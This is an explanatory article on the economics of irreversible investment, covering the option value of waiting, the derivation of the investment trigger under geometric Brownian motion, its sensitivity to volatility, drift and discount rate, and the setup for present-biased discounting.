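# Irreversible investment under exponential discounting: the option-value trigger and how present-biased discounting changes it

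## What decision does the irreversible investment problem describe?

In economics and finance, the irreversible investment problem is the choice of when to spend money that the investor cannot get back. The investor has the right to pay a fixed cost once, now or at any later date, for a project whose value changes randomly over time. Examples include a firm deciding when to build a steel plant, a mining company deciding when to develop a deposit, and a government considering a canal through a wetland.

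Economists call the theory of this choice "real options" because the right to invest resembles a call option, a financial contract that lets its holder buy a share at a set price. The holder can watch the share price before deciding, buying if it rises and losing only what the option cost if it falls. A firm that can postpone a project is in a similar position.

### Net present value and sunk costs

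Money due later is worth less than money in hand, because money in hand can earn interest. At 10% a year, 110 due in a year is worth 100 today, and 100 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 100/0.10 = 1,000. Net present value (NPV) applies this conversion to a whole project. The investor adds up the present values of all the cash the project should bring in, on average, and subtracts the cost I:

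NPV = (sum over all years t of expected cash in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t) − I

Here r is the interest rate. Business schools teach students to invest whenever the result is positive, that is, whenever value exceeds cost. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) argues that this rule is wrong when the spending is irreversible and the investor can delay it.

Spending is often irreversible. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel collapses, other steel companies will not pay much for it. One firm's advertising is of no use to another firm. Any firm could use office equipment and trucks, but buyers cannot tell good used ones from bad, so they offer a low price for all of them. Capital controls can trap a foreign investor's money, and the costs of hiring and firing make spending on new workers partly irreversible.

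The ability to wait matters just as much. If a mineral lease is about to expire, or a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, the investor must act now or never, and Pindyck notes that the ordinary NPV rule then applies. The rule also holds if the investor can always recover the full cost, because an early investment could be reversed without loss.

### A factory that can wait a year

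The standard illustration is a widget factory. Dixit and Pindyck use it to introduce the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the main textbook of the field, and Siddiqui (2011) works through it in *TIØ 1*, a set of lectures on energy finance, with the following numbers. The factory costs 1,600, takes no time to build, and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal odds, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

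The average future price is 200, so the factory is worth 200 + 200/0.10 = 2,200 and the NPV of building today is 600. The investor does better by waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up, even though the textbook rule is to build today because the NPV is positive. With probability one half, the price rises, and the investor pays 1,600 a year from now (1,455 in today's money) and collects 300 a year from then on (3,000 in today's money), for a gain of 1,545. The expected value of waiting is half of that, or 773. The option value of waiting, meaning the value of the right to invest later minus the value of investing now, is 773 − 600 = 173.

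Splitting the two policies by outcome makes it easier to see where the 173 comes from. All the figures are in today's money.

| | Price rises to 300 | Price falls to 100 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 1,600 | −400 | 600 |
| Wait, build only after a rise | 1,545 | 0 | 773 |
| Gain from waiting | −55 | 400 | 173 |

If the price rises, the investor owns the factory under either policy, and waiting has cost a year's revenue of 200, less the 145 saved by paying the 1,600 a year late. If the price falls, waiting has saved the investor from buying a factory worth less than it cost. The 3,000 of revenue after a rise appears in both rows and cancels out. So the price at which the investor should stop waiting depends on the size of the possible fall, but not on the size of the possible rise. Siddiqui, following the economist Ben Bernanke, calls this the bad news principle.

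In Siddiqui's example, next year's price is either 50% higher or 50% lower than today's, and building at once makes sense only if today's price is at least 249. At that price the factory is worth about 2,740, or 1.7 times its cost. Under the NPV rule, the investor would build at any price above 145. Siddiqui then adds a third date, so that the price can move again a year later. The critical price rises to about 300, and the factory must be worth a little over twice its cost, because the investor now has more news to wait for.

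Fear of risk does not explain why waiting is better. The investor could sell widgets in advance at 200 each and lock in the 2,200, but the NPV of building today would still be 600, less than the value of waiting. Uncertainty about the building cost can also make waiting better. If the price stays at 200 and next year's building cost is either 2,400 or 800, waiting is worth 636 in Siddiqui's figures, compared with 600 for building today.

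### Where the idea came from

The argument first appeared in environmental economics in 1974, in separate papers by Claude Henry and by Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their problem as a planner's choice to preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the planner learns the true benefits only when the second period starts. A planner who decides everything today, using the average of those unknown benefits, undervalues preservation. Arrow and Fisher called the shortfall quasi-option value, which the OECD, in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

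Fisher claimed that quasi-option value and the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's book are the same thing. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the value of new information, which is the environmental economists' quantity, and the value of postponement itself, which exists even without uncertainty. In the factory example, an investor who waits a year and then builds regardless gets an average gain of 600 a year late, worth 545 today, so postponement alone loses 55. News about the price lets the investor avoid a loss of 500 half the time, which is worth 227 today. Subtracting 55 from 227 gives the 173 in the table, allowing for rounding. The two quantities are closely related, but readers moving between the two literatures should check which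 one an author means.

The finance side of the theory began when Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, tried to explain why firms borrow less than the tax advantages of debt would seem to justify. Myers observed that part of a firm's market value lies in projects it has not started yet. Each of these projects is a call option on a real asset, and the exercise price is the future investment. A firm with heavy debts will sometimes let a good option lapse because its creditors would take much of the gain. The abstract of the journal version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), used the phrase "real options".

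Brennan and Schwartz (1985), in *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, went beyond the analogy with options and applied the mathematics of option pricing to mines and other natural resources. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel developed the model that became standard, which they circulated in 1982 and published in 1986. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) opens with a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always build the canal later but cannot restore the ecology once it has built it, so benefits should exceed costs by some definite margin before construction starts. McDonald and Siegel find that, under ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait until benefits are double the cost. In one of their cases, the project is worth what it costs, so its NPV is zero, yet the right to undertake it whenever the holder chooses is worth 25 cents per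 dollar of cost.

### A value that moves at random

In the factory example all the news arrives on one day. McDonald and Siegel let it arrive continuously, by assuming that the project's value follows geometric Brownian motion. This is a random process whose percentage changes have a constant mean and a constant volatility. For a project value X, the usual notation is

dX = αX dt + σX dB

where dX is the change in X over a very short time dt. The drift α is the average growth rate, the volatility σ sets how widely growth scatters around that average, and dB is a random shock with mean zero, independent of all the shocks before it. Because each change is proportional to X, the value can shrink towards zero but cannot go below it. X is also a present value already: it is what the project's future cash would be worth if the investor built today.

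Suppose a project is worth 1 now, with no drift (α = 0) and a volatility of 20% a year. Its average future value stays at 1, but the actual value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 0.80 and 1.20 after one year, and between about 0.62 and 1.38 after four. An investor who waits can build if the value turns out high and stay out if it turns out low.

With a process like this and no expiry date, the problem is the same every time X returns to a given level. The best policy is therefore to invest the first time X reaches a fixed value, called the trigger.

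### Three ways to discount

The drawback of waiting is that the payoff comes later, so the trigger depends on how the investor weighs later payoffs against sooner ones. A discount function D(t) gives the value today of one unit of money due in t years. The discount rate at a given delay is the percentage by which that value falls per year of further delay.

The standard models use exponential discounting, D(t) = e^(−ρt), with the same rate ρ at every delay. People do not seem to discount this way. *The Hyperbolic Consumption Model* (Angeletos, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) reports that laboratory and field studies find much higher discount rates in the short run than in the long run. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Grenadier and Wang, 2006) gives the example of someone who would take two apples in 101 days over one apple in 100 days, but would take one apple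 today over two tomorrow. No constant daily rate can produce both choices. Economists call this pattern present bias.

The hyperbolic function D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) has a single parameter, and its discount rate starts at k and falls steadily as the delay grows. The quasi-hyperbolic function, which Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) brought into wide use, is cruder but easier to work with. It divides time into a present period and everything after it, discounts both at ρ, and multiplies everything after the present by an extra factor δ below 1.

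For investment problems Grenadier and Wang use a version in which the present has no fixed length. They treat the investor as a series of "selves", and a new self takes over at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The current self applies the factor δ to whatever arrives after the handover. Averaged over the possible handover dates, one unit due in t years is worth

D(t) = δe^(−ρt) + (1 − δ)e^(−(ρ+λ)t)

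which is a weighted average of two exponential functions, a patient one and an impatient one.

The table below compares all of these, with ρ = 4%, δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.08. The hyperbolic column uses k = 0.08 so that its discount rate starts at 8%, the same as in the random-handover column. In the fixed-present column, the present lasts one year.

| Delay (years) | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic, fixed present | Quasi-hyperbolic, random handover |
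| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.862 | 0.462 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.556 | 0.335 | 0.486 |
| 25 | 0.368 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.209 |
| 50 | 0.135 | 0.200 | 0.068 | 0.069 |

With a fixed present, the value halves as soon as the present ends. The random handover makes that drop gradual, and the discount rate falls from 8% towards 4%. The hyperbolic rate keeps falling, to 1.6% by year 50, which is why the hyperbolic investor values the very distant future more than the exponential investor does. Neither quasi-hyperbolic column ever rises above the exponential column, so a present-biased investor of that kind is more impatient than the exponential investor at every horizon, which makes the exponential investor a less obvious benchmark than it sounds.

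A present-biased investor may also rank the same two investment dates differently as they draw near, and so may abandon a plan that once looked best. An investor who foresees this has a reason to invest before a later self can make a choice the current self would not want. Grenadier and Wang describe a conflict between this motive to invest early and the benefit of waiting under uncertainty.

Suppose the project costs 1, its value has no drift and a volatility of 20%, and the investor discounts at a constant 4%. At what project value should the investor stop waiting and invest? If the investor also gives half weight to everything that comes after a future self takes over, does that trigger value rise or fall, and by how much?

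## How is the exponential investor's trigger derived?

The running example has I = 1, α = 0, σ = 20% and ρ = 4%, with no expiry date on the right to invest. In symbols, the investor's problem is

V(X) = max over τ of E[e^(−ρτ)(X_τ − I)]

Here τ is the date of investment, X_τ is the project's value on that date, and E is the average over all the paths X might take from today's level. The investor follows a rule, such as "invest the first time X reaches 1.5", so τ is not known in advance. The rule may use only what the investor has seen so far. Choosing the best rule is called an optimal stopping problem. An investor who never invests gets zero.

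The drift α must be below ρ. Investing after t years, whatever the project is then worth, has an expected present value of Xe^((α−ρ)t) − Ie^(−ρt). If α were equal to ρ or higher, this value would keep rising with t, so the investor could always do better by waiting longer.

The problem is the same every time X returns to a given level, so the decision can depend only on the current X. With an expiry date, the trigger would depend on the time left, and on the last day it would equal the cost. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) adds that, for a process like this one, if investing is best at one value of X, it is also best at every higher value. Suppose investing is best at X = 3. At X = 4 the investor has the same project plus one extra unit of value. That unit grows at α on average, but the investor discounts it at the higher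 rate ρ, so waiting loses on the extra unit and gains nothing on the other three.

### The expected discount factor

Pick any trigger X̂ above today's X, and let T be the random date on which X first reaches it. On that date the investor receives X̂ − I, which is a known sum. Only the date is uncertain, so the policy is worth

E[e^(−ρT)] × (X̂ − I)

In McDonald and Siegel's solution, the first factor is the expected discount factor, which is the average value today of one unit of money that arrives when X reaches X̂.

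To calculate it, look for a power β such that e^(−ρt)X^β neither rises nor falls on average. Discounting pulls this quantity down at a rate ρ. The movement of X pushes it up at a rate αβ + ½σ²β(β − 1). The αβ comes from the drift. The other term comes from volatility: when β is above 1 the curve X^β bends upwards, so a rise in X adds more than an equal fall takes away. The two forces balance when

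½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ

The left side is 0 at β = 0 and equals α, which is less than ρ, at β = 1. One root is therefore negative and the other is above 1. The root above 1 is β1:

β1 = [−(α − σ²/2) + √((α − σ²/2)² + 2ρσ²)] / σ²

In the running example the equation is 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, with roots 2 and −1, so β1 = 2.

Because e^(−ρt)X^β1 stays level on average, its average at the moment X reaches X̂ equals its value today. That is, E[e^(−ρT)] × X̂^β1 = X^β1, and so

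E[e^(−ρT)] = (X/X̂)^β1

Paths that never reach X̂ add nothing, because X stays below X̂ on them while e^(−ρt) shrinks to zero. The negative root would not work, since X^(−1) grows without limit as X falls towards zero. Thijssen (2013) proves the formula for a wide class of random processes in *An Easy-To-Use Toolkit for Solving Optimal Stopping Problems*. The proof uses Dynkin's formula, a theorem that makes the "stays level on average" argument exact.

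The investor chooses X̂ to maximise (X/X̂)^β1 × (X̂ − I). The table compares trial values of X̂ for the running example, with X starting at 1.

| Trigger X̂ | Chance of ever reaching it | Expected discount factor | Payoff on arrival, X̂ − I | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.444 | 0.50 | 0.222 |
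| 1.75 | 0.57 | 0.327 | 0.75 | 0.245 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 1.50 | 0.240 |
| 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 2.00 | 0.222 |
| 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 3.00 | 0.188 |

The best trigger is 2. The value of the right to invest changes little near that trigger. An investor who uses 1.75 loses 2% of that value, and one who uses 2.5 loses 4%. An investor who follows the NPV rule and invests at 1 loses all of it.

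In general, the derivative with respect to X̂ is zero when X̂ = β1(X̂ − I), which gives

X* = β1/(β1 − 1) × I

Since β1 is above 1, X* is finite and greater than the cost. Putting X* back into the formula gives the value of the right to invest:

V(X) = (X/X*)^β1 × (X* − I) for X below X*, and V(X) = X − I from X* upwards

In the running example V(X) = X²/4 below the trigger.

The trigger X* does not depend on today's X, which multiplies the value of every trigger by the same factor, X^β1, and so cannot change which one is best. Dixit and his co-authors show that the trigger is also independent of today's X for other continuous processes. To climb from 1 to 2, X has to pass through 1.5, so the discount factor for the whole climb is the factor from 1 to 1.5 times the factor from 1.5 to 2. The first factor is the same for every trigger above 1.5, so an investor who reconsiders at 1.5 picks the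 same trigger.

### What the numbers mean at X = 1

At X = 1 the project is worth what it costs, so its NPV is zero, but the right to invest is worth 0.25. An investor who waits for X = 2 has a 50% chance of ever investing. Saphores, in *Barriers and Optimal Investment Rules*, gives the chance of ever reaching X̂ as (X/X̂)^(1−2α/σ²) when α is positive but less than σ²/2. With no drift the exponent is 1, so the chance of reaching 2 from 1 is 1/2. The same result follows from the average of X staying at 1. Each path either reaches 2 or falls towards 0, so the two outcomes must be equally likely to give an average of 1.

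A project with no drift dwindles in half of all cases because its value is volatile. A 20% fall followed by a 20% rise takes a value of 1 to 0.96. Over time the typical path loses about 2% a year, while a few very good paths keep the average at 1.

The 0.25 is the product of a one-half chance of arrival, an average discount factor of one half on the paths that arrive, and a payoff of 1. At 4%, a fixed wait of about 17 years gives a discount factor of one half. The average wait on the paths that arrive is longer, about 35 years, because early arrivals keep most of their value and so raise the average discount factor.

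McDonald and Siegel's double-the-cost result and their 25 cents per dollar come from a case with no drift, a discount rate of 2% and a variance σ² of 0.02, which is a volatility of about 14% a year. They considered this variance "not unreasonable", noting that the stock market's is about 0.04. The running example doubles both the discount rate and the variance but gets the same answers because, without drift, β1 depends only on their ratio, through the equation β(β − 1) = 2ρ/σ². When the two are equal, β1 is 2 and the trigger is exactly twice the cost. This factor of two is calculated from the model, not measured from what firms do, and the ratio of trigger to cost changes considerably with the parameters, as the next section shows.

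### The trigger as a markup

Choosing a trigger is like setting a price. A monopolist who raises the price earns more on each sale and sells less. An investor who raises the trigger earns more on arrival and arrives later, or never. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal show that the two problems have the same solution. A monopolist with unit cost c sets a price P such that

(P − c)/P = 1/ε

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The investor's trigger satisfies

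(X* − I)/X* = 1/β1

and β1 is also an elasticity. Because the discount factor is (X/X̂)^β1, raising the trigger by 1% lowers it by about β1 per cent.

With β1 = 2, raising the trigger by 1% lowers the discount factor by about 2%. Suppose the investment costs 1. At a trigger of 1.5, a 1% increase raises the payoff from 0.50 to 0.515, a gain of 3%, so the trigger is too low. At a trigger of 3, a 1% increase raises the payoff from 2 to 2.03, a gain of only 1.5%, so the trigger is too high. The optimal trigger is 2, where the gain and the loss are both about 2%.

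The trigger is a fixed multiple of cost only because X follows geometric Brownian motion, under which a 1% rise is equally likely at any level. If the size of X's movements did not depend on its level (arithmetic Brownian motion), the investor would add a fixed sum to the cost. If X tended to return to a normal level, the elasticity would depend on the trigger. With a discount rate of 5%, a volatility of 20% and a normal level of 1, Dixit and colleagues calculate an elasticity of 1.4 for a trigger of 1 and 8.54 for a trigger of 2, because X seldom rises as far as 2. Geometric Brownian motion with the same discount rate and volatility, and no drift, gives 2.16 at every trigger. Dixit and colleagues suggest that managers may find it easier to judge this elasticity than to value an option, but they do not test this.

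### The differential equation

Textbooks usually derive the trigger by treating the right to invest as an asset and asking how its value V(X) must behave while the investor waits. The right pays no income. An investor who is willing to go on holding it must therefore expect its value to grow at ρ. Over a short time dt, this means E[dV] = ρV dt. Itô's lemma, the version of the chain rule that applies to random processes, expresses the left side through the slope V′ and the curvature V″:

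½σ²X²V″ + αXV′ − ρV = 0, for X below X*

The αXV′ term is the gain from drift. The ½σ²X²V″ term is the gain from volatility, which is positive when V bends upwards. (An investor who can trade assets whose prices move with X can reach a similar equation without any personal discount rate, which a later section explains.)

Any power of X that satisfies the quadratic above also solves this equation. The general solution is

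V(X) = AX^β1 + BX^b

where b is the negative root, −1 in the running example. A, B and X* are all unknown, and Grenadier and Wang set out the three conditions that determine them.

V(0) = 0 because X can never rise from zero, so the right to invest is worth nothing if the project is worth nothing. The term BX^b grows without limit as X approaches zero, so B must be 0.

The value-matching condition is V(X*) = X* − I. At X*, the investor pays I and gives up the right to invest in exchange for a project worth X*, so the right must be worth exactly X* − I. If it were worth more, the investor would not give it up.

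V′(X*) = 1 is the smooth-pasting condition. The payoff X − I rises one for one with X, so V must have the same slope where the two meet, at X*.

With B = 0, value matching gives AX*^β1 = X* − I, and smooth pasting gives β1AX*^(β1−1) = 1. Multiplying the second equation by X* and dividing by the first gives β1 = X*/(X* − I), which implies the same trigger as before.

Smooth pasting, the least obvious of the three conditions, replaces explicit maximisation over X̂. Every trigger satisfies value matching. In the running example, a trigger X̂ gives the curve AX² with A = (X̂ − 1)/X̂², which meets the line X − 1 at X̂. A larger A makes the right to invest more valuable at every X, so the investor wants the largest A that a trigger can produce. With A = 0.222, the curve crosses the line at 1.5 and 3, which is why those two triggers have the same value in the table. With any A above 0.25, the curve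 lies entirely above the line, so no trigger produces it. At A = 0.25, the curve touches the line at X = 2 without crossing it, so the two have the same slope there, as smooth pasting requires.

Thijssen shows this for a general payoff F(X). If φ(X) is the waiting curve (here X^β1), a trigger X̂ is worth φ(X) × F(X̂)/φ(X̂). Setting the derivative with respect to X̂ to zero gives

F′(X̂) = φ′(X̂) × F(X̂)/φ(X̂)

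The left side is the slope of the payoff at the trigger, and the right side is the slope of the value of waiting. Smooth pasting is therefore the first-order condition for the best trigger. McDonald and Siegel credit the economist Robert Merton with showing this equivalence in 1973.

An investor who ignored the condition could improve on the plan by waiting a little longer. At a trigger of 1.5, for example, the curve 0.222X² has a slope of 0.67, while the payoff has a slope of 1. If X has just reached 1.5 and the investor waits one more month, X typically moves about 0.087 up or down. After a rise, the investor invests and gains 0.587. After a fall, the investor goes back to waiting for 1.5, which is worth 0.444. The average, discounted by a month, is 0.514, compared with 0.500 from investing at once. At X = 2, where the slopes are equal, the same test gives 0.998 for waiting and 1.000 for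 investing at once. Dixit's *The Art of Smooth Pasting* (1992) gives a longer heuristic treatment of such conditions.

### Checking that the candidate is best

The differential equation and its three conditions yield a candidate solution. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *The High Contact Principle with Reward Functions Involving Initial Points*, describe the usual practice as guessing a solution and then verifying it. "High contact" is an older name for smooth pasting, which they trace to work by Paul Samuelson and Henry McKean in 1965. Verifying the candidate requires showing that no rule, including rules that are not triggers, yields more than V(X).

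Two facts are enough, apart from technical conditions. The first is that V is never less than the payoff from investing. Below the trigger in the running example, V exceeds that payoff by X²/4 − (X − 1) = (X − 2)²/4, which cannot be negative. This gap is the option value of waiting, and it is 0.25 at X = 1, about 0.06 at X = 1.5, and zero at X = 2.

The other fact is that e^(−ρt)V(X) never rises on average. Below the trigger it stays level on average, by the differential equation. Above the trigger V is X − I, which changes on average by αX − ρ(X − I) a year after discounting. In the running example this is −0.04(X − 1), which is negative for every X above 2. In general it is negative when X exceeds ρI/(ρ − α), and the trigger always lies above that level because the quadratic implies that αβ1 is less than ρ. At the trigger itself, smooth pasting prevents a rise. With a kink like the one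 at 1.5, the discounted value would rise on average, as the one-month test showed.

Now take any rule τ. Then

E[e^(−ρτ)(X_τ − I)] ≤ E[e^(−ρτ)V(X_τ)] ≤ V(X)

The left inequality holds because V is at least the payoff, and the right one holds because discounted V never rises on average. So no rule is worth more than V(X), and the trigger rule is optimal because it is worth exactly V(X).

Cox (2019), in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, shows the same reasoning in a setting with almost no mathematics. A walker on a line of integers steps left or right with equal odds, must stop at either end, and collects an undiscounted payoff that depends on where they stop. The value of the game is the lowest concave curve on or above the payoffs, shaped like a string pulled tight over pegs of different heights. The walker should stop wherever this curve touches the payoff and otherwise keep walking.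 In the investment problem, discounting and drift replace the straight segments of the curve with AX^β1.

Thijssen complains that applied papers typically check only that V is smooth and solves the differential equation, and neglect the inequalities. For this problem the omission is harmless. His shortcut is to check that the waiting curve is more convex than the payoff, which plays the role of a second-order condition, and X^β1 bends upwards while X − I is straight. With other payoffs it can matter. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, write the conditions in a compact form, which for a single project reads:

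½σ²X²V″ + αXV′ − ρV ≤ 0 and V ≥ X − I, with at least one of them an equality at every X

They use these conditions to show that a published solution for an investor choosing between two projects was wrong. A later section covers this case.

*Resolvent-Techniques For Multiple Exercise Problems* (2013) also gives this trigger, describing it as the well-known solution for an American call option with no expiry date, which the holder may exercise at any time.

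### A project that pays over time

So far the investor has received the whole value X at once, as a builder does who sells the finished building. Many projects pay an income instead. Suppose the project pays p a year for ever after investment, and p follows geometric Brownian motion with the same α and σ. Expected income t years from now is pe^(αt), and discounting it at ρ and adding up over all future dates gives

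X = p/(ρ − α)

Since ρ − α is a constant, X rises and falls by the same percentages as p, and the lump-sum solution applies unchanged. The investor should invest when p/(ρ − α) reaches X*, or

p* = β1/(β1 − 1) × (ρ − α)I

Grenadier and Wang reach the same formula by solving the differential equation in p, with the option's value equal to p*/(ρ − α) − I and its slope equal to 1/(ρ − α) at the trigger. An investor with a constant discount rate is indifferent between a lump sum and an income stream of equal present value. Grenadier and Wang show that this equivalence fails for a present-biased investor, because present bias changes how the investor values the income stream.

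In the running example, an income of p is worth p/0.04. Under the NPV rule, the investor would invest at p = 0.04, when the income just covers 4% interest on the cost. The trigger is higher, at p* = 0.08, when the annual income is 8% of the cost.

In the income version, an investor who delays the project at p = 0.08 gives up income of 0.08 a year but saves 0.04 a year in interest on the project's cost, so waiting has a net cost of 0.04 a year. The benefit of waiting is the volatility term in the differential equation, ½σ²X²V″. At X = 2, where V″ is 0.5, this benefit is ½ × 0.04 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.04 a year, which equals the net cost.

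## What raises or lowers the trigger?

Volatility, drift and the discount rate affect the lump-sum trigger, X* = β1/(β1 − 1) × I, only through β1. A higher β1 means a lower trigger. For example, the ratio β1/(β1 − 1) is 2 when β1 is 2 and 1.5 when β1 is 3.

β1 is the root above 1 of ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ. Near that root the left side rises with β. A higher σ or α adds to the left side at every β above 1, so the left side reaches ρ at a smaller β, and the trigger goes up. A higher ρ takes a larger β to match, and the trigger goes down.

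### Volatility and the bad news principle

In the running example, with α = 0 and ρ = 4%, the formulas give:

| Volatility σ | β1 | Trigger X* | Value of the right to invest at X = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 | 0.36 |

Higher volatility raises both the value of the right to invest and the trigger. The right is worth more because a large fall hurts a waiting investor no more than a small one, since the investor stays out either way, while a large rise brings a large gain. McDonald and Siegel use the same reasoning to explain the higher trigger, but it is a poor guide there because the trigger depends on the possible falls.

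The bad news principle, which the widget factory illustrated, comes from Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. Under this principle, an investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability of learning next period that the investment was a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

Bernanke applies the rule to an economy that imports energy, just after its suppliers have formed a cartel. Firms can install energy-using machines, which do best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving ones, which do best if it lasts. Both earn a positive return, and idle funds earn nothing. Even so, risk-neutral investors may buy neither until the cartel's future is clearer, because they cannot convert one kind of machine into the other.

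Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, extends the principle to a project that pays an income forever. An investor who builds today and one who waits until income is slightly higher collect the same income once the second has built. They differ only before then, when the first collects income and the second puts off paying the cost. Maoz shows that building today is best if the project would cover its cost even if income could fall from today's level but never rise above it.

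In the running example, the trigger income of 0.08 a year just meets this test. Discounted at 4%, that income is worth 2. If income stayed at 0.08 whenever good news would have lifted it, but still fell on bad news, the stream would be worth 1, which is the cost. At a volatility of 30%, the same capped stream would be worth 0.72, because the falls are larger and no rises make up for them. The investor then needs an income of about 0.11 before building.

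Changes that affect only incomes above the trigger do not move the trigger. Suppose a regulator limits the project's income to 0.10 a year, however strong demand becomes. When income is 0.08, this limit cuts the project's value from 2 to about 1.47, but the investor still builds at 0.08 because the limit lowers the value of waiting by exactly as much as it lowers the value of building.

Higher volatility can raise the trigger even when it makes the project more valuable. In *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, Pindyck (1986) studies a firm that can leave a unit of capacity idle when demand is weak. This limits the firm's losses from weak demand while it still gains from strong demand, so each unit is worth more when demand is volatile. The option to buy the unit later gains even more value, so the trigger rises. In Pindyck's numerical example, the demand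 level at which the firm adds capacity rises from 1.5 without uncertainty to 2.45 at a volatility of 20% and 3.44 at 40%.

### Drift, and the limit of no uncertainty

As σ shrinks towards zero in the running example, the trigger falls to 1, the cost of the project, and the NPV rule becomes correct. This happens because the project's value has no drift. If a project's value grows, waiting can be worthwhile even when the investor knows the future exactly.

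An investor who delays a project worth X for a year loses (ρ − α)X, which is the interest on X less the growth in X. The delay also saves ρI, the interest on the cost. The two are equal at

X* = ρ/(ρ − α) × I

Wong (2006) uses this formula as the certainty case in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model*. With growth of 2% a year and a discount rate of 4%, the trigger is 2, the same as in the running example, but here the investor isn't waiting for new information.

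In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) state this condition as a general rule that the investor should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate. Here the reward is X − I. At X = 1.5 it is 0.5 and grows by 0.03 a year, or 6%, so the investor waits. At X = 2 it is 1 and grows by 0.04 a year, or 4%, so the investor builds. If the project does not grow, neither does the reward, and the investor should build as soon as the reward is positive.

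With volatility at 20% and the discount rate at 4%, a drift of 2% raises the trigger from 2 at zero drift to 3.41, and a drift of 3% raises it to 6.37. The trigger grows without limit as the drift approaches the discount rate, because delay then loses almost no value. A drift of −2% lowers the trigger to 1.58. McDonald and Siegel find that there is some reason to wait even when a project's value is falling rapidly. For a project that loses 25% of its value a year on average, with a discount rate of 2% and a variance of 0.04, equal to the stock market's, the trigger is still 8% above cost.

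### The discount rate

A higher discount rate lowers the trigger when the investment pays a lump sum and raises it when the investment pays an income over time. The table shows both triggers for the running example.

| Discount rate ρ | β1 | Lump-sum trigger X* | Income trigger p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.62 | 2.62 | 0.052 |
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.080 |
| 8% | 2.56 | 1.64 | 0.131 |
| 12% | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.180 |

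(The 12% row is ρ + λ, the higher of the two rates in the present-biased investor's discount function.)

The lump-sum investor is like a builder who sells the finished building. Greater impatience makes a later sale worth less to the builder but does not change the buyer's price X, so the builder accepts a lower price.

An investor who keeps the building and collects the rent must value the rent at their own discount rate. Rent of 0.08 a year is worth 2 at a discount rate of 4%, but only 1 at 8%, which just covers the cost. The more impatient investor will invest at a smaller multiple of the cost, 1.64 instead of 2, but at 8% the rent must reach 0.131 a year to be worth that much. Impatience reduces both the value of waiting and the value of the rent, and the second effect is always larger, so the rent needed to trigger investment rises.

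The proof takes two lines. The income trigger is p* = (ρ − α)β1/(β1 − 1) × I. The equation for β1 gives αβ1 = ρ − ½σ²β1(β1 − 1), so

(ρ − α)β1 = ρβ1 − ρ + ½σ²β1(β1 − 1) = (β1 − 1)(ρ + ½σ²β1)

Dividing by β1 − 1 and multiplying by I gives

p* = (ρ + ½σ²β1) × I

Both ρ and β1 rise with the discount rate, so p* does too. Wong (2008), in *On the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, rearranges the quadratic in the same way, but to show that β1 exceeds 1.

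In this form, the income must cover the interest on the cost, ρI, plus a premium for volatility, ½σ²β1I. These are 0.04 and 0.04 at a discount rate of 4%, and 0.08 and 0.051 at 8%. A higher drift α lowers β1, which lowers p* but raises X*. p* falls because faster-growing income is worth more, so a smaller initial income is enough.

These results depend on α staying the same when ρ changes. In the standard theory of share options, a higher interest rate makes a call option more valuable because it also raises the expected return on the share. McDonald and Siegel point out that the same would be true of the option to invest if the drift rose one for one with the discount rate, but they consider a fixed drift more natural for a project. In the running example, raising ρ to 8% and α to 4% together would lift the lump-sum trigger from 2 to 2.78.

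The risk of losing the project altogether lowers the trigger, as a higher discount rate does. McDonald and Siegel consider an innovator whose product may become worthless when a rival launches a better one. If that could happen at any moment, at a constant average rate, the investor adds that rate to ρ. A risk of 4% a year would lower the lump-sum trigger from 2 to 1.64.

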